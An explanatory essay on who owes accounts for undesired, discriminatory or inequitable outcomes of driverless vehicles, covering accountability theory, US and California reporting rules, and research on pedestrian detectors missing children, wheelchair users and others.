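# Accountability for discriminatory and unequal outcomes of automated decisions, and the accounts owed to passengers and bystanders

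## What does it mean to owe an account for what an automated system did?

Automated systems drive taxis, sort job applications and help to decide who gets a loan. When one injures somebody, rules usually require a report and an investigation. But many unwelcome results injure nobody, as when a car fails to stop for a pedestrian, a ride never arrives, or an applicant never hears back. Accountability for automated decisions concerns who must explain such results, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is inadequate.

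Suppose a driverless taxi fails to yield to a woman in a wheelchair who has started across a marked crossing. She stops in time, and nobody is harmed. She wants to know why the taxi did not stop, and so does its passenger, who saw her but had no brake to press. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research, lists both of them among the people who may want explanations from a driverless vehicle. It is debatable whether a duty to answer should extend beyond accidents, but it is easier to say what such a duty would consist of.

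### Actor and forum

An account is a statement of what a system did, why, and who answers for it, given to someone entitled to ask. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can question it, judge it and seek correction. Mulgan's *'Accountability'*, a 2000 article on how far the term had spread, took its core sense to be calling a person to account for their actions. Omeiza and colleagues draw from Mulgan the idea of a social exchange in which one side seeks answers and rectification, and the other responds and, if necessary, accepts responsibility. A letter to the woman at the crossing that explained what happened but led to no correction would complete only half of that exchange.

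*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) describes accountability, in Omeiza and colleagues' summary, as the ability to determine whether a system's decision complied with procedural and substantive standards, and to hold someone responsible if it did not. A decision can meet one kind of standard and fail the other. A substantive standard, such as a traffic rule that vehicles give way to people on a crossing, concerns the result. A procedural standard, such as a requirement that the company test the car's response to wheelchair users before putting it on the road, concerns how the result came about.

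This assumes that a standard exists. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), which builds on a definition by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, points out that evaluating conduct requires a clear idea of what is acceptable and some form of evidence. There is usually a rule for yielding at a crossing, but there may be none for how long a wheelchair user can be made to wait for a taxi with a ramp. In that case, the person asking for an account has to argue for a standard as well as show that it was breached.

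The model of accountability that writers on algorithms have borrowed most directly comes from public administration. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a journalist, a parliament or a court, and need not be the actor's superior. In the taxi case, the obvious actor is the operator, the organisation that runs the cars in service. The developer, which built the driving system and may be a separate company, could also be the actor. The wheelchair user, the passenger, the city's licensing authority and a court could each be a forum.

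Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only giving information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still gets people redress. Lindberg's definition is narrower on this point, separating the right to penalise an actor for refusing to explain from any right to penalise the act itself. Under this definition, an operator might owe the woman an answer, and be fined for withholding it, without owing anything for the failure to yield.

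Punishment is only one way for the exchange to end. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of accountability across several disciplines, lists four remedies from the literature on public services: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, compensating for harm, and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. For someone who was not injured but will use the same crossing tomorrow, the guarantee is probably the most valuable of the four.

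Bovens's model describes relations that both sides already recognise, but an operator may deny that it owes her anything. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, applied the model to algorithms and criticised it for this limitation. In one example, residents demand to know which chemicals a manufacturer releases into the local water, and the manufacturer refuses because no law obliges it to tell them. Johnson thinks it wrong to conclude that the manufacturer is simply not accountable, because the demand may be an early step in forming a practice that norms or legislation later make firm. That seems to be how such duties arise, but it is little help to the first people who ask, because they cannot compel a reply.

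### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Responsibility has two common senses, which Cranefield and Oren call forward-looking and backward-looking. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to perform some task, and backward-looking responsibility is a causal link between someone's behaviour and a failure. An engineer who trained the taxi's detection software may be responsible in both senses without ever facing a question from anyone outside the company. Cranefield and Oren report that Mulgan uses responsibility for internal matters of culpability and professional ethics, and accountability for external scrutiny.

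Omeiza and colleagues, again drawing on Mulgan, add that accountability cannot be shared. Management practice has a similar rule that several people may work on a task, but one person has the authority to approve or reject it. This rule is doubtful as a description of driverless vehicles. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) point out in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that technological action is often spread over many people at different levels and times. The rule makes more sense as advice to whoever sets up the service to decide beforehand who will answer.

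Liability is legal or financial responsibility, and it can exist without any account. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of strict liability in US product law, under which a person injured by a poor design can recover damages without anyone having to establish why the manufacturer chose it. Conversely, the woman at the crossing was not injured and may have no claim for damages, but the operator could still owe her an explanation.

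Transparency is the availability of relevant information about a system. It does not require anyone to ask for an account or give one, and Johnson argues that the debate on algorithms has wrongly equated it with accountability. Someone always chooses what to disclose, so the disclosure may not help anyone judge a bad decision. On Jonathan Fox's scale, which Cranefield and Oren describe, an institution that only gives access to existing information is transparent in a weak sense. If others can also demand answers from it, there is "soft" accountability. "Hard" accountability also requires a power to sanction or compensate. A taxi company's published safety report, on its own, belongs at the bottom of that scale.

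Williams and colleagues survey the terms that fill AI policy documents, such as transparency, interpretability and explainability. They argue that these concepts also depend on accountability, because they have little practical effect unless somebody can call an organisation to account for falling short of them. They find answerability, the need to explain or give an account, at the core of accountability. Answerability gives the other concepts their force and determines how much of each a situation requires. Once it is clear who must answer, to whom, for what, by which standards and for what purpose, one can work out what information has to be available and in what form.

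The word "accountability" easily loses this meaning. Bovens cites a survey by Melvin Dubnick that found the word in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, though most of those bills hardly used it again. Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, which an organisation may claim for itself, from accountability as a mechanism, through which others can hold it to account. Mulgan worried that stretching the term weakens the importance of external scrutiny. An operator can claim the virtue of accountability without giving the woman anywhere to send her question.

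### A machine can explain, but who answers?

In principle, the taxi could generate an explanation itself. Omeiza and colleagues expect driverless vehicles to do so, in terms the person asking can understand, to help people assign responsibility. That responsibility must still fall on a person or an organisation, because software that produces the sentence "I accept responsibility" cannot pay compensation, lose an operating licence or decide to withdraw a fleet from the road.

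Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that AI systems be able to provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a human, partly so that decision-makers cannot use the system to avoid accountability. A policy statement of the US Association for Computing Machinery, quoted by Johnson, goes further by holding institutions responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. On that principle, "we do not know why the car did it" would be a poor account and would not excuse the institution that used the algorithm.

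Cranefield and Oren, by contrast, want software agents to both give and demand accounts. In their fictional example, robots deliver supplies after an earthquake and one arrives hours late. The human operator questions it, learns that it followed a rule about when to request a new aerial map, and changes the rule for all the robots. Several drones later break down because the operator had postponed their maintenance, and a supervisor traces the fault to the operator's failure to consult a technician. The robots explain themselves and accept corrections well, but people still judge the accounts and order the remedies, so the example gives no reason to think that a machine could be ultimately accountable.

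There is less agreement on whether an organisation is enough. Bovens allows it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, writing about the companies that build the most advanced AI, demand a named person behind every consequential decision and reject both "the model" and "the organisation" as answers. They also hold that a record of a decision provides answerability but not accountability, which requires that the explanation can lead to correction, institutional change or, where warranted, sanction. (Their "answerability" is thus thinner than that of Williams and colleagues, who follow Helen Nissenbaum in counting the consequences as part of it.)

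Naming a person risks making them a scapegoat. Williams and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which a human inside a complex automated system takes the blame when the whole system malfunctions. In a taxi fleet, that human might be a remote assistant who was watching several cars at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that naming someone should keep responsibility for decisions from getting lost in committees, without blaming one individual for an institution's failure. It is probably safer for the person at the crossing if the operator answers to her and holds named people accountable internally.

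### What the vehicle does, and two ways to explain it

Whoever gives the account will need to know where in the vehicle the failure began. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a digital picture of the surroundings, showing what objects are there, where they are and how they are moving. Planning uses that picture to predict what others will do, compares the risks of possible manoeuvres and chooses one. Control carries out the chosen manoeuvre using the steering, throttle and brakes. An event recorder stores time-stamped data on what the vehicle sensed, planned and did.

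Very different failures look the same from the kerb. The perception system may have missed the woman or registered her as a stationary object. It may have detected her correctly while the planner predicted that she would wait. Or the plan may have been sound, but the car braked too late. Each failure needs a different repair, possibly by a different company. Only the recorder's data can show afterwards which failure occurred, and Omeiza and colleagues cite criticism that existing recorders store too little to reconstruct a vehicle's behaviour even around an accident.

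An outcome-based explanation covers what the system perceived, decided and did in a single event. *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's practical guidance for the automotive field, describes this as what the vehicle has seen, would do and has done. A process-based explanation covers how people designed, tested and governed the system, including any steps they took to make it fair. The distinction comes from guidance by the Alan Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. That guidance was mainly meant for decisions about people, such as those on credit and recruitment, but Williams and colleagues see no reason in principle why it should not also cover a vehicle's decision to brake.

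Omeiza and colleagues write that a process-based explanation should show, as examples of fairness, whether the designers took adequate measures to give pedestrians with reduced mobility more time to cross, and whether pedestrian detection is equally accurate for people of colour. The two kinds of explanation answer different parts of the woman's question. She might learn from the other kind that the planner predicted she would wait, and from the process-based kind whether anyone had checked that prediction against the way people in wheelchairs cross a road.

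### Undesired, discriminatory and inequitable outcomes

Omeiza and colleagues say that undesired, discriminatory and inequitable outcomes need accounting for, as well as accidents. The categories overlap, but they raise different questions.

An undesired outcome is one that the affected person or the operator did not want, whether or not it is unfair or unlawful. For example, a taxi might brake hard for a drifting plastic bag, making its passenger miss a train. A discriminatory outcome involves worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, or an unjustified rule or practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An example is booking software that turns down riders because they have registered a disability. An inequitable outcome is an unfair distribution of benefits or burdens between groups or places, and it may well be legal. For example,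 a fleet might keep its cars near the business district, so that residents of a poorer suburb routinely wait three times as long.

The definition of a discriminatory outcome covers both direct and indirect discrimination. The booking software discriminates directly, because the disability is the reason for the refusal. Indirect discrimination results from a rule that is the same for everyone. For example, if every taxi drives off when a passenger has not boarded within two minutes, wheelchair users will lose more rides than others, and the rule discriminates indirectly unless the operator can justify it. Removing the protected characteristic from the data does not reliably prevent either form. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that AI systems easily reconstruct such characteristics from other information, such as age and gender from shopping patterns.

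The failure at the crossing was certainly undesired, but neither the woman nor the passenger could tell from what they saw whether it was also discriminatory, since the taxi might have failed to yield to anyone in that spot. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some discrimination shows up only in aggregate. The form of discrimination also affects how much a person must show before anyone has to explain. Describing US law in 2017, they wrote that in most discrimination cases the complainant must first offer some evidence of intentional bias. In certain areas, including employment, housing and criminal jury selection, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a particular race or gender were enough to shift the burden of explanation to the decision-maker. A single near miss provides neither evidence of intent nor statistics of this kind.

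## Why should the duty to account reach beyond accidents?

Omeiza and colleagues wrote in a 2021 survey that undesired, discriminatory and inequitable outcomes need accounting for. At the time, the industry was mostly discussing crashes. Honda wanted laws to settle in advance who is responsible when a fully automated car has an accident. Others proposed a "black box" like an aircraft's flight recorder, or mathematical models for deciding who was at fault. The survey adds that people with no direct part in managing the vehicle should be able to request an intelligible explanation as soon as the undesired action occurs. Its examples are passengers and "auxiliary drivers", who ride in the car and can take over some of the driving. Bystanders are not among the examples, but the wording does not exclude them.

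The passage makes this claim in two sentences, with little argument. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by an overlapping team, repeats the claim on the grounds that accountability helps build trust and confidence. That is a weak basis for a duty, because an operator that could win trust through advertising would no longer have a reason to account to anyone.

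The 2021 survey also describes the Molly problem, a case from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an unoccupied self-driving car hits her, and nobody sees it happen. An explanation of what the car observed, and which road rules and signs it acted on, would give investigators clues to the cause. If the car instead passed half a metre in front of her, there would still be no witness or driver and the car's data would be just as informative, but no investigator would read it.

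### What the current rules capture

The US federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The current rules, set out in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and run until April 2028. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The rules apply if the automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact.

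A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an airbag opens, if the crash involves a driverless vehicle and ends with a tow-away, or if a vehicle strikes a "vulnerable road user", a category that expressly includes people travelling in wheelchairs. Less serious crashes of driverless vehicles go into a monthly report if they cause more than $1,000 of damage. Those that cause less damage are also included if the driverless vehicle struck something or no other vehicle was involved.

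Even an unverified complaint or a news story alleging a crash counts as notice and starts the time limit for reporting. NHTSA intends to publish most of each report, but companies may ask it to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and all or part of the narrative, which is probably what a bystander would most want to read.

The definition of a crash leads to some odd distinctions. If a driverless taxi scratches the wheel of a woman's wheelchair, the company must report it within five days, but it has nothing to report if the taxi narrowly misses her. Even if she jerks backwards to avoid the taxi, tips over and breaks her wrist, the incident seems to fall outside the definition, because no vehicle hit anything.

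Before the 2025 amendment narrowed the rules, companies had to report every crash of a driverless vehicle, and the most serious ones within a day. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed to extend the scheme for another three years, that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up until several days later.

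NHTSA may still investigate incidents that involve no crash, and it is considering standards for them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles and tests to measure them. The federal regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, listed the project at the pre-rule stage, with a first request for comments scheduled for October 2026. These competencies could give someone who was nearly hit a standard to appeal to, but because they would cover only how a vehicle drives, they would not address whom it picks up.

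California has gone further. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced rules that let the police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car commits a moving violation. Companies must also supply data on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, officers could issue these notices from July 1, 2026, and a company has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can suspend the permit of a company that ignores its requests for information, so it is a forum with real power even when there has been no collision.

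California's requirement to keep recordings still applies only when there is a collision. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the vehicle to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and requires that data to be kept for three years afterwards. A company may keep more, but this rule does not require it to save anything from a near miss.

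The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Their role is to understand and reduce the risk of harm, not to establish blame or liability. In 2025 the British government said it aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how it works in practice.

### Four events without a crash

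Suppose first that a taxi fails to yield to a pedestrian, who stops in time. Federal rules would not require a report. In California, an officer who saw it could issue a notice, but most crossings have no officer watching. The new data on hard braking would not capture the incident, because the taxi did not brake. Such data is better at detecting needless hard braking than failures to yield. In Britain, an inspector might in principle look into the incident if somebody reported it.

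Refused rides and long waits are not crashes, and the new kinds of data that California's DMV collects do not include them. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which separately licenses passenger services, does collect aggregated data on trips, including wheelchair-accessible ones. That data might reveal poor service across a district, but one person could not learn from it why no car came. The British inspectors' concern with harm on the road also fits these cases badly.

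The rules protect a stranded passenger better, at least when the vehicle cannot move. A company applying to deploy driverless taxis in California must report any immobilisation in the previous 12 months. It must also provide a two-way link through which remote staff can help passengers when a vehicle fails. But if a taxi drops a passenger on the wrong side of a locked gate and drives away, the passenger is stranded even though the vehicle was never immobilised.

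None of these four events would reliably leave a public record. None would produce a federal crash report, the kind of record most clearly meant for publication. An entry in a regulator's dataset gives the regulator some help, but a passenger may never learn that it exists.

### The argument for a wider duty

Driverless vehicles can harm people without hitting them. A woman who finds that driverless taxis may not stop for her might start taking a longer route, and a refused ride can mean a missed hospital appointment. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023), in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, note frequent reports of malfunctions causing delays and congestion in cities that tested robotaxis. According to Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, the agency says that driverless vehicles have driven into emergency scenes and blocked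 ambulances. Someone waiting for a blocked ambulance could suffer far more than the owner of a dented bumper, but only the collision that caused the dent is sure to require a report.

Small harms also repeat. A human driver who misjudges a wheelchair user does so in one car, whereas a fleet running the same software can make the same mistake at every crossing until someone changes the software. Suppose a fleet meets wheelchair users at crossings 20,000 times a month and misjudges one encounter in a thousand. Twenty people a month would be frightened, and each could reasonably think it was a fluke. Claims Journal reports that Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. A few bad drives can therefore point to a problem in many cars.

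People affected by an automated decision cannot see what caused the outcome. A pedestrian at a crossing does not know which part of the system failed, and someone refused a ride cannot tell a shortage of cars from a rule that excludes her. Researchers have tested whether detectors miss some kinds of pedestrian more often than others, but no pedestrian could discover this at a crossing. The operator is much better placed to find out, if it kept the data.

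But without a trigger, the operator does not have to investigate. It may well study near misses for its own engineering purposes, but it can choose which ones, and outsiders may never learn the results. The incidents that drew federal attention without a crash involved emergency crews and school buses, and fire departments and school districts have staff who can compare notes and complain to a regulator. Wheelchair users who have each had one bad experience in different parts of a city are much less likely to find one another.

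I find this argument persuasive on the need for someone to look, but a little less persuasive on the demand in the survey for an instant answer.

A quick reply matters to a stranded passenger deciding whether to get out. California shows that fast contact is feasible by requiring a company's remote staff to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Pedestrians have no equivalent line. For the woman at the crossing, a quick reply matters less than saving the data before it disappears. NHTSA's experience with one-day crash reports also suggests that speed achieves little when the recipient cannot act on the information immediately.

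### Objections

Taken literally, the 2021 claim covers almost everything a vehicle does. A taxi that yields to a pedestrian delays its passenger, and one that keeps to the speed limit annoys the driver behind. California has faced a similar problem with its reports on disengagements, the occasions when the automated system is switched off. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that stakeholders pressed for reports of system failures instead, to avoid burdensome reporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The DMV adopted the new measure.

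That was a reasonable response to over-reporting, but a threshold can exclude important cases. If the taxi's software ran as designed but wrongly predicted that the woman would wait, the error may not count as a system failure.

Accounts also cost money. NHTSA estimates that its crash reporting takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the requirement. That is about ten full-time jobs spread over more than 80 companies, so reporting crashes is fairly cheap. Near misses, refusals and long waits are surely far more common, and staff would have to answer some of them. The cost is a good reason not to investigate every complaint fully, but a weak reason to ignore them all.

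Another objection is that human drivers owe no such account. A driver who fails to yield usually drives on, so it may seem unfair to hold a driverless car to a higher standard. But a pedestrian can shout at a human driver, and a police officer can stop the car and ask what happened. California's notices restore some of that accountability for cars with no driver to stop. An explanation from one careless driver would also do little for anyone else, whereas correcting a fleet's software could protect everyone who uses the crossing.

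Regulators do not always use human drivers as the standard. NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, where no human would use it. If the absence of a driver can justify removing some duties, it can also justify adding others. The comparison with human drivers is more convincing for isolated annoyances, such as one jerky stop, where an explanation would probably change nothing.

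### Where to set the threshold

One option is to require an account when the outcome is serious enough, which could mean any case in which someone had to get out of the way, even if the vehicle never touched them. This would cover the woman at the crossing but miss long waits and many refusals, which do their damage by accumulating. It would also work badly if it relied on the vehicle to detect the danger, because a vehicle that never detected the woman would have no near miss to log. The worst failures of perception could then be the least likely to qualify. Complaints from people would therefore have to count, as they already do for crashes.

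NHTSA seems to have used repetition as its test for when companies must address problems at emergency scenes. In Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), the agency's head says companies must quickly address a "clear pattern", and Popa reports that the agency wanted their solutions by the end of July. This test suits faults in shared software and spares an operator from explaining every unusual stop. But it does nothing for the first people affected, and it works only if someone is already counting incidents.

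Counting incidents also puts small groups at a disadvantage. A fleet may meet so few wheelchair users that even a serious fault affecting all of them produces only a handful of events a year. Measuring the share of encounters that go wrong would be fairer, but the operator would then need to know how many wheelchair users its cars had met.

A link to a protected characteristic could justify an account after a single event, such as a refused ride. But this test would not cover faults that endanger everyone equally, and it might not cover longer waits in a poorer suburb. The person asking for an account may also be unable to prove the link, since she is often asking in order to find out whether one exists. A plausible link would have to be enough at this stage.

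Since these tests miss different cases, meeting any one of them should probably be enough to require an explanation. A lower bar makes sense for preserving data, because saving a few minutes of recordings takes few resources and a later account may be impossible without them. A prompt complaint that gives a time and place could be enough. The woman at the crossing might still have to argue for an explanation, but the recordings would have been kept.

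## Are some pedestrians less likely to be detected by a driverless vehicle?

Suppose the recordings from the crossing show that the taxi never detected the woman in the wheelchair. That would explain the near miss, but she could still ask whether the taxi misses wheelchair users more often than other people. One recording is not enough to tell, so researchers run detection software on thousands of street images and compare how often it misses different groups. There is strong evidence that it misses children more often than adults. Results for skin tone conflict, and very few studies cover disabled people.

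### How researchers score a detector

A pedestrian detector draws a rectangular box round each person it finds in an image and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. To test the detector, human annotators also draw boxes round the people in the image. A person counts as detected if one of the detector's boxes overlaps the annotators' box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover between them, and most tests require at least 50%.

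Suppose the annotators' box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 60%. The person counts as detected under the 50% rule but as missed under a stricter 75% rule.

Engineers also choose a confidence threshold and ignore any box that scores below it. A high threshold removes false alarms, which can make a car brake for nothing, but it also discards some real people. The miss rate is the share of people present whom the detector fails to detect:

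miss rate = people missed ÷ (people detected + people missed)

Suppose a set of images contains 100 adults and 20 children, and a detector finds 80 of the adults and 12 of the children. It misses 20% of the adults and 40% of the children, so it is twice as likely to miss a child as an adult. The gap of 20 percentage points is what researchers call the equal opportunity difference. If engineers lower the detector's threshold and it finds 90 adults and 16 children, the gap halves to 10 points, but the detector is still twice as likely to miss a child. With only 20 children in the images, one more detection changes their miss rate by five points.

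### Children, women and the dark

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, compared eight detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street photographs taken by cameras on vehicles. Four detect many kinds of object and four detect only pedestrians. Two annotators judged gender and age by eye, labelling only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. With skin-tone labels added from an earlier project, the study had 20,115 pedestrians labelled by age, 16,070 by gender and 3,513 by skin tone. It later appeared in a journal as *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

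Its main finding is that the detectors missed children more often than adults. On average they missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, so they were about 85% more likely to miss a child. The abstract's figure of 20.14% for this gap is the difference in percentage points. The gap between women and men was only 1.19 points.

Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children, against 19,524 adults. To check whether this imbalance had distorted the result, Li and colleagues discarded up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap remained for every detector. Martim Brandão also found a higher miss rate for children in earlier work on older kinds of detector.

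Size is probably the main cause. Children take up fewer pixels, and the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to have smaller bounding boxes. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) used a driving simulator to change the pedestrian while keeping the town the same. Their detector also did worse on small bodies, but the disadvantage disappeared when the pedestrian was close to the car. However, a car that first detects a child at close range has less room to stop.

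The age gap in Li and colleagues' study was wider at night (25.48 points) than by day (22.45 points). Both figures are larger than the overall gap of 20.14, apparently because adults appeared in night-time images more often than children did. One night-time dataset supplied 21% of the adults but 12% of the children. Detectors miss more people of every kind at night, so pooling the images raises the adults' miss rate more than the children's and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

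The gender gap is tiny overall but larger at night. In the first version of the study, the detectors missed women and men about equally often by day, but at night they missed 40.05% of women and 36.55% of men. The revised version still reports that poor light puts women at a disadvantage. I would treat the finer breakdowns with caution, because every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rainy images contained only about 20 children.

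### Why the studies disagree about skin tone

In the first version of their study, titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed 38.58% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.05% of light-skinned ones, a gap of about 7.5 percentage points. In the revised version, the gap is 0.44 points and the title no longer mentions skin.

Almost all of the original gap came from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Both missed 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians, while YOLOX missed 8.08% of light-skinned pedestrians and RetinaNet missed 10.76%. The average gap across the other six detectors was about a quarter of a percentage point. The revised study sorts its images by contrast, and neither YOLOX nor RetinaNet misses more than about 5% of dark-skinned pedestrians at any contrast level.

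The people in the images seem to be the same in both versions, because the four pedestrian-only detectors have identical miss rates for children, to the second decimal place. The miss rates for children changed for all four general-purpose detectors, so Li and colleagues probably ran those detectors again, perhaps using different sizes of the same models. If so, the original finding on skin tone came mostly from two unusual sets of results. However, Pathiraja and colleagues cite the first version as evidence that detectors miss people with darker skin more often.

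An older study found a gap in the same direction as that first version did. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight models on street images and scored them by average precision, which rewards finding people and penalises false alarms. When a detection had to overlap a person's labelled box by 75% to count, the models averaged 67.1% for people with lighter skin and 55.9% for people with darker skin. At 50% overlap, the averages were 92.0% and 91.4%.

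The models drew boxes around people with darker skin almost as reliably as around people with lighter skin, but the boxes fitted less well. Li and colleagues used the 50% rule, under which their revised result nearly matches the 2019 one. A badly fitting box could still matter if the car uses it to judge where somebody is standing, but this is a different failure from not detecting the person.

The 2019 comparison also included only 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. Wilson and colleagues calculated that they would need about 12,000 and 4,000, respectively, to confirm a true gap of five points. Li and colleagues reused the 2019 team's labels for another part of the same dataset, which covered 2,724 people with lighter skin and 789 with darker skin. These samples were considerably larger but still well short of the numbers needed.

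Pathiraja and colleagues got different results for skin tone within a single study. They tested one newer detector on FACET, a collection of photographs made for checking the fairness of image software, and it generally did better on people with lighter skin. When they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on people with darker skin by most measures. In simulation, skin tone made little difference, but they used only one pedestrian for each tone, and the figures were almost fully clothed.

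They suspect that the reversal depends on who else is in the image. A detector proposes many boxes for each image, and it may distribute them unevenly when people with different skin tones appear together.

Lighting does not have a consistent effect either. In the FACET photographs, people with lighter skin were easier to detect in good light, but this advantage largely vanished in dim light, where one might expect it to be greatest. Wilson and colleagues also found an advantage for lighter skin by day, but the reverse at night, when their sample included only 15 people with darker skin.

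Annotators judge skin tone from the photograph, so they may put a person standing in shadow in the darker-skinned group. If that happens often, the group will contain more badly lit people, and a detector that performs poorly in shadow will appear to perform poorly on darker skin. Wilson and colleagues reduced the guesswork by using only large, clear figures and keeping a label only if at least two of three annotators agreed. Their results therefore don't cover small or distant pedestrians, who are the hardest to detect.

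On this evidence, I doubt that detectors of this kind miss dark-skinned pedestrians at a rate close to the one in the 2023 headline. A gap of a few percentage points is still possible, because none of these samples is large enough to rule it out.

### Posture and mobility aids

Some differences in detection are unrelated to who the pedestrian is. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. They used existing records of where each person's joints were, and whether anything hid them, to work out automatically how people were standing and which way they were facing, rather than asking annotators to judge.

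With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.47% of pedestrians on average. They missed people with straight, parallel legs 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart or bent. They missed people side-on to the camera 6.3 points more often than people with their backs to it, and 3 points more often than people facing it. When something hid a hip, knee or ankle, the miss rate rose by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for a joint in the arm or shoulder and 4.7 for part of the head.

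These weaknesses are a problem for a driverless car because a person crossing in front of it is usually side-on, and someone standing with parallel legs may be waiting at the kerb to cross. Size does not explain the pattern, because the differences persisted when Khoshkdahan and colleagues kept only the larger pedestrian figures.

Detection rates depend heavily on the choice of confidence threshold. One version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector, missed about 6% of pedestrians when the researchers accepted every detection and 62% when they required a confidence of 0.75. For another detector, F2DNet, the same change widened the gap in miss rates between pedestrians seen from the side and from behind from 2.2 to 7.7 percentage points. An engineer who raises the threshold to stop needless braking may therefore make detection less equal without intending to.

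The woman at the crossing would learn little about wheelchairs from any of these studies. Li and colleagues left out disability because they thought it was too hard to identify consistently from a vehicle's camera. Examples are also scarce. In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) wrote that people with disabilities were absent from the large datasets then in use. So they added wheelchair and cane users to a driving simulator and collected 383 real images, mostly from online videos, that included 264 people in wheelchairs and 209 with canes.

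Zhang and colleagues trained software to outline people and their mobility aids, and found that it generally failed to detect canes even with many training examples. *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023), a research poster from the same group, reported more broadly that leading perception models failed on people with mobility aids.

A newer test had more hopeful results for wheelchair users, who were among the easiest people to detect. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walking frames and canes, labelled about 28,000 images and used most of them to train seven detectors. At 50% overlap, YOLOX, one of the detectors, had an average precision of 88.9% for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 66.2% for pedestrians without an aid and 16.2% for cane users.

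The low score for canes partly reflects labelling errors, which are less alarming than missed pedestrians. The detectors had to identify the type of pedestrian as well as find them, and they often labelled a cane user as a pedestrian without an aid. A car that made this mistake would still detect the person, but it might overestimate how fast they could cross.

The good score for wheelchairs should also be treated with caution. The volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use mobility aids, and they shared three wheelchairs in one car park on one day. The camera was on a four-metre pole, well above the usual height of a camera on a car. Liu and colleagues have shown that detectors can learn to recognise wheelchair users when they have enough examples, but only the developer of a particular taxi's software can say whether it was trained on enough of them.

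### What a test on single images leaves out

All these studies tested research software, mostly on separate still images. Some of the software is old, such as Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015 and appears in several of the studies. A driverless taxi in service may combine cameras with lidar and radar, and it can track a person from one image to the next. Li and colleagues' study therefore does not show that a driverless taxi fails to detect 44% of children.

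Extra sensors should help most in poor light. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it much less than a camera. It is less clear that lidar would close the age gap, because a child also reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult at the same distance. Some vehicles rely on cameras alone, and the image tests are more relevant to them.

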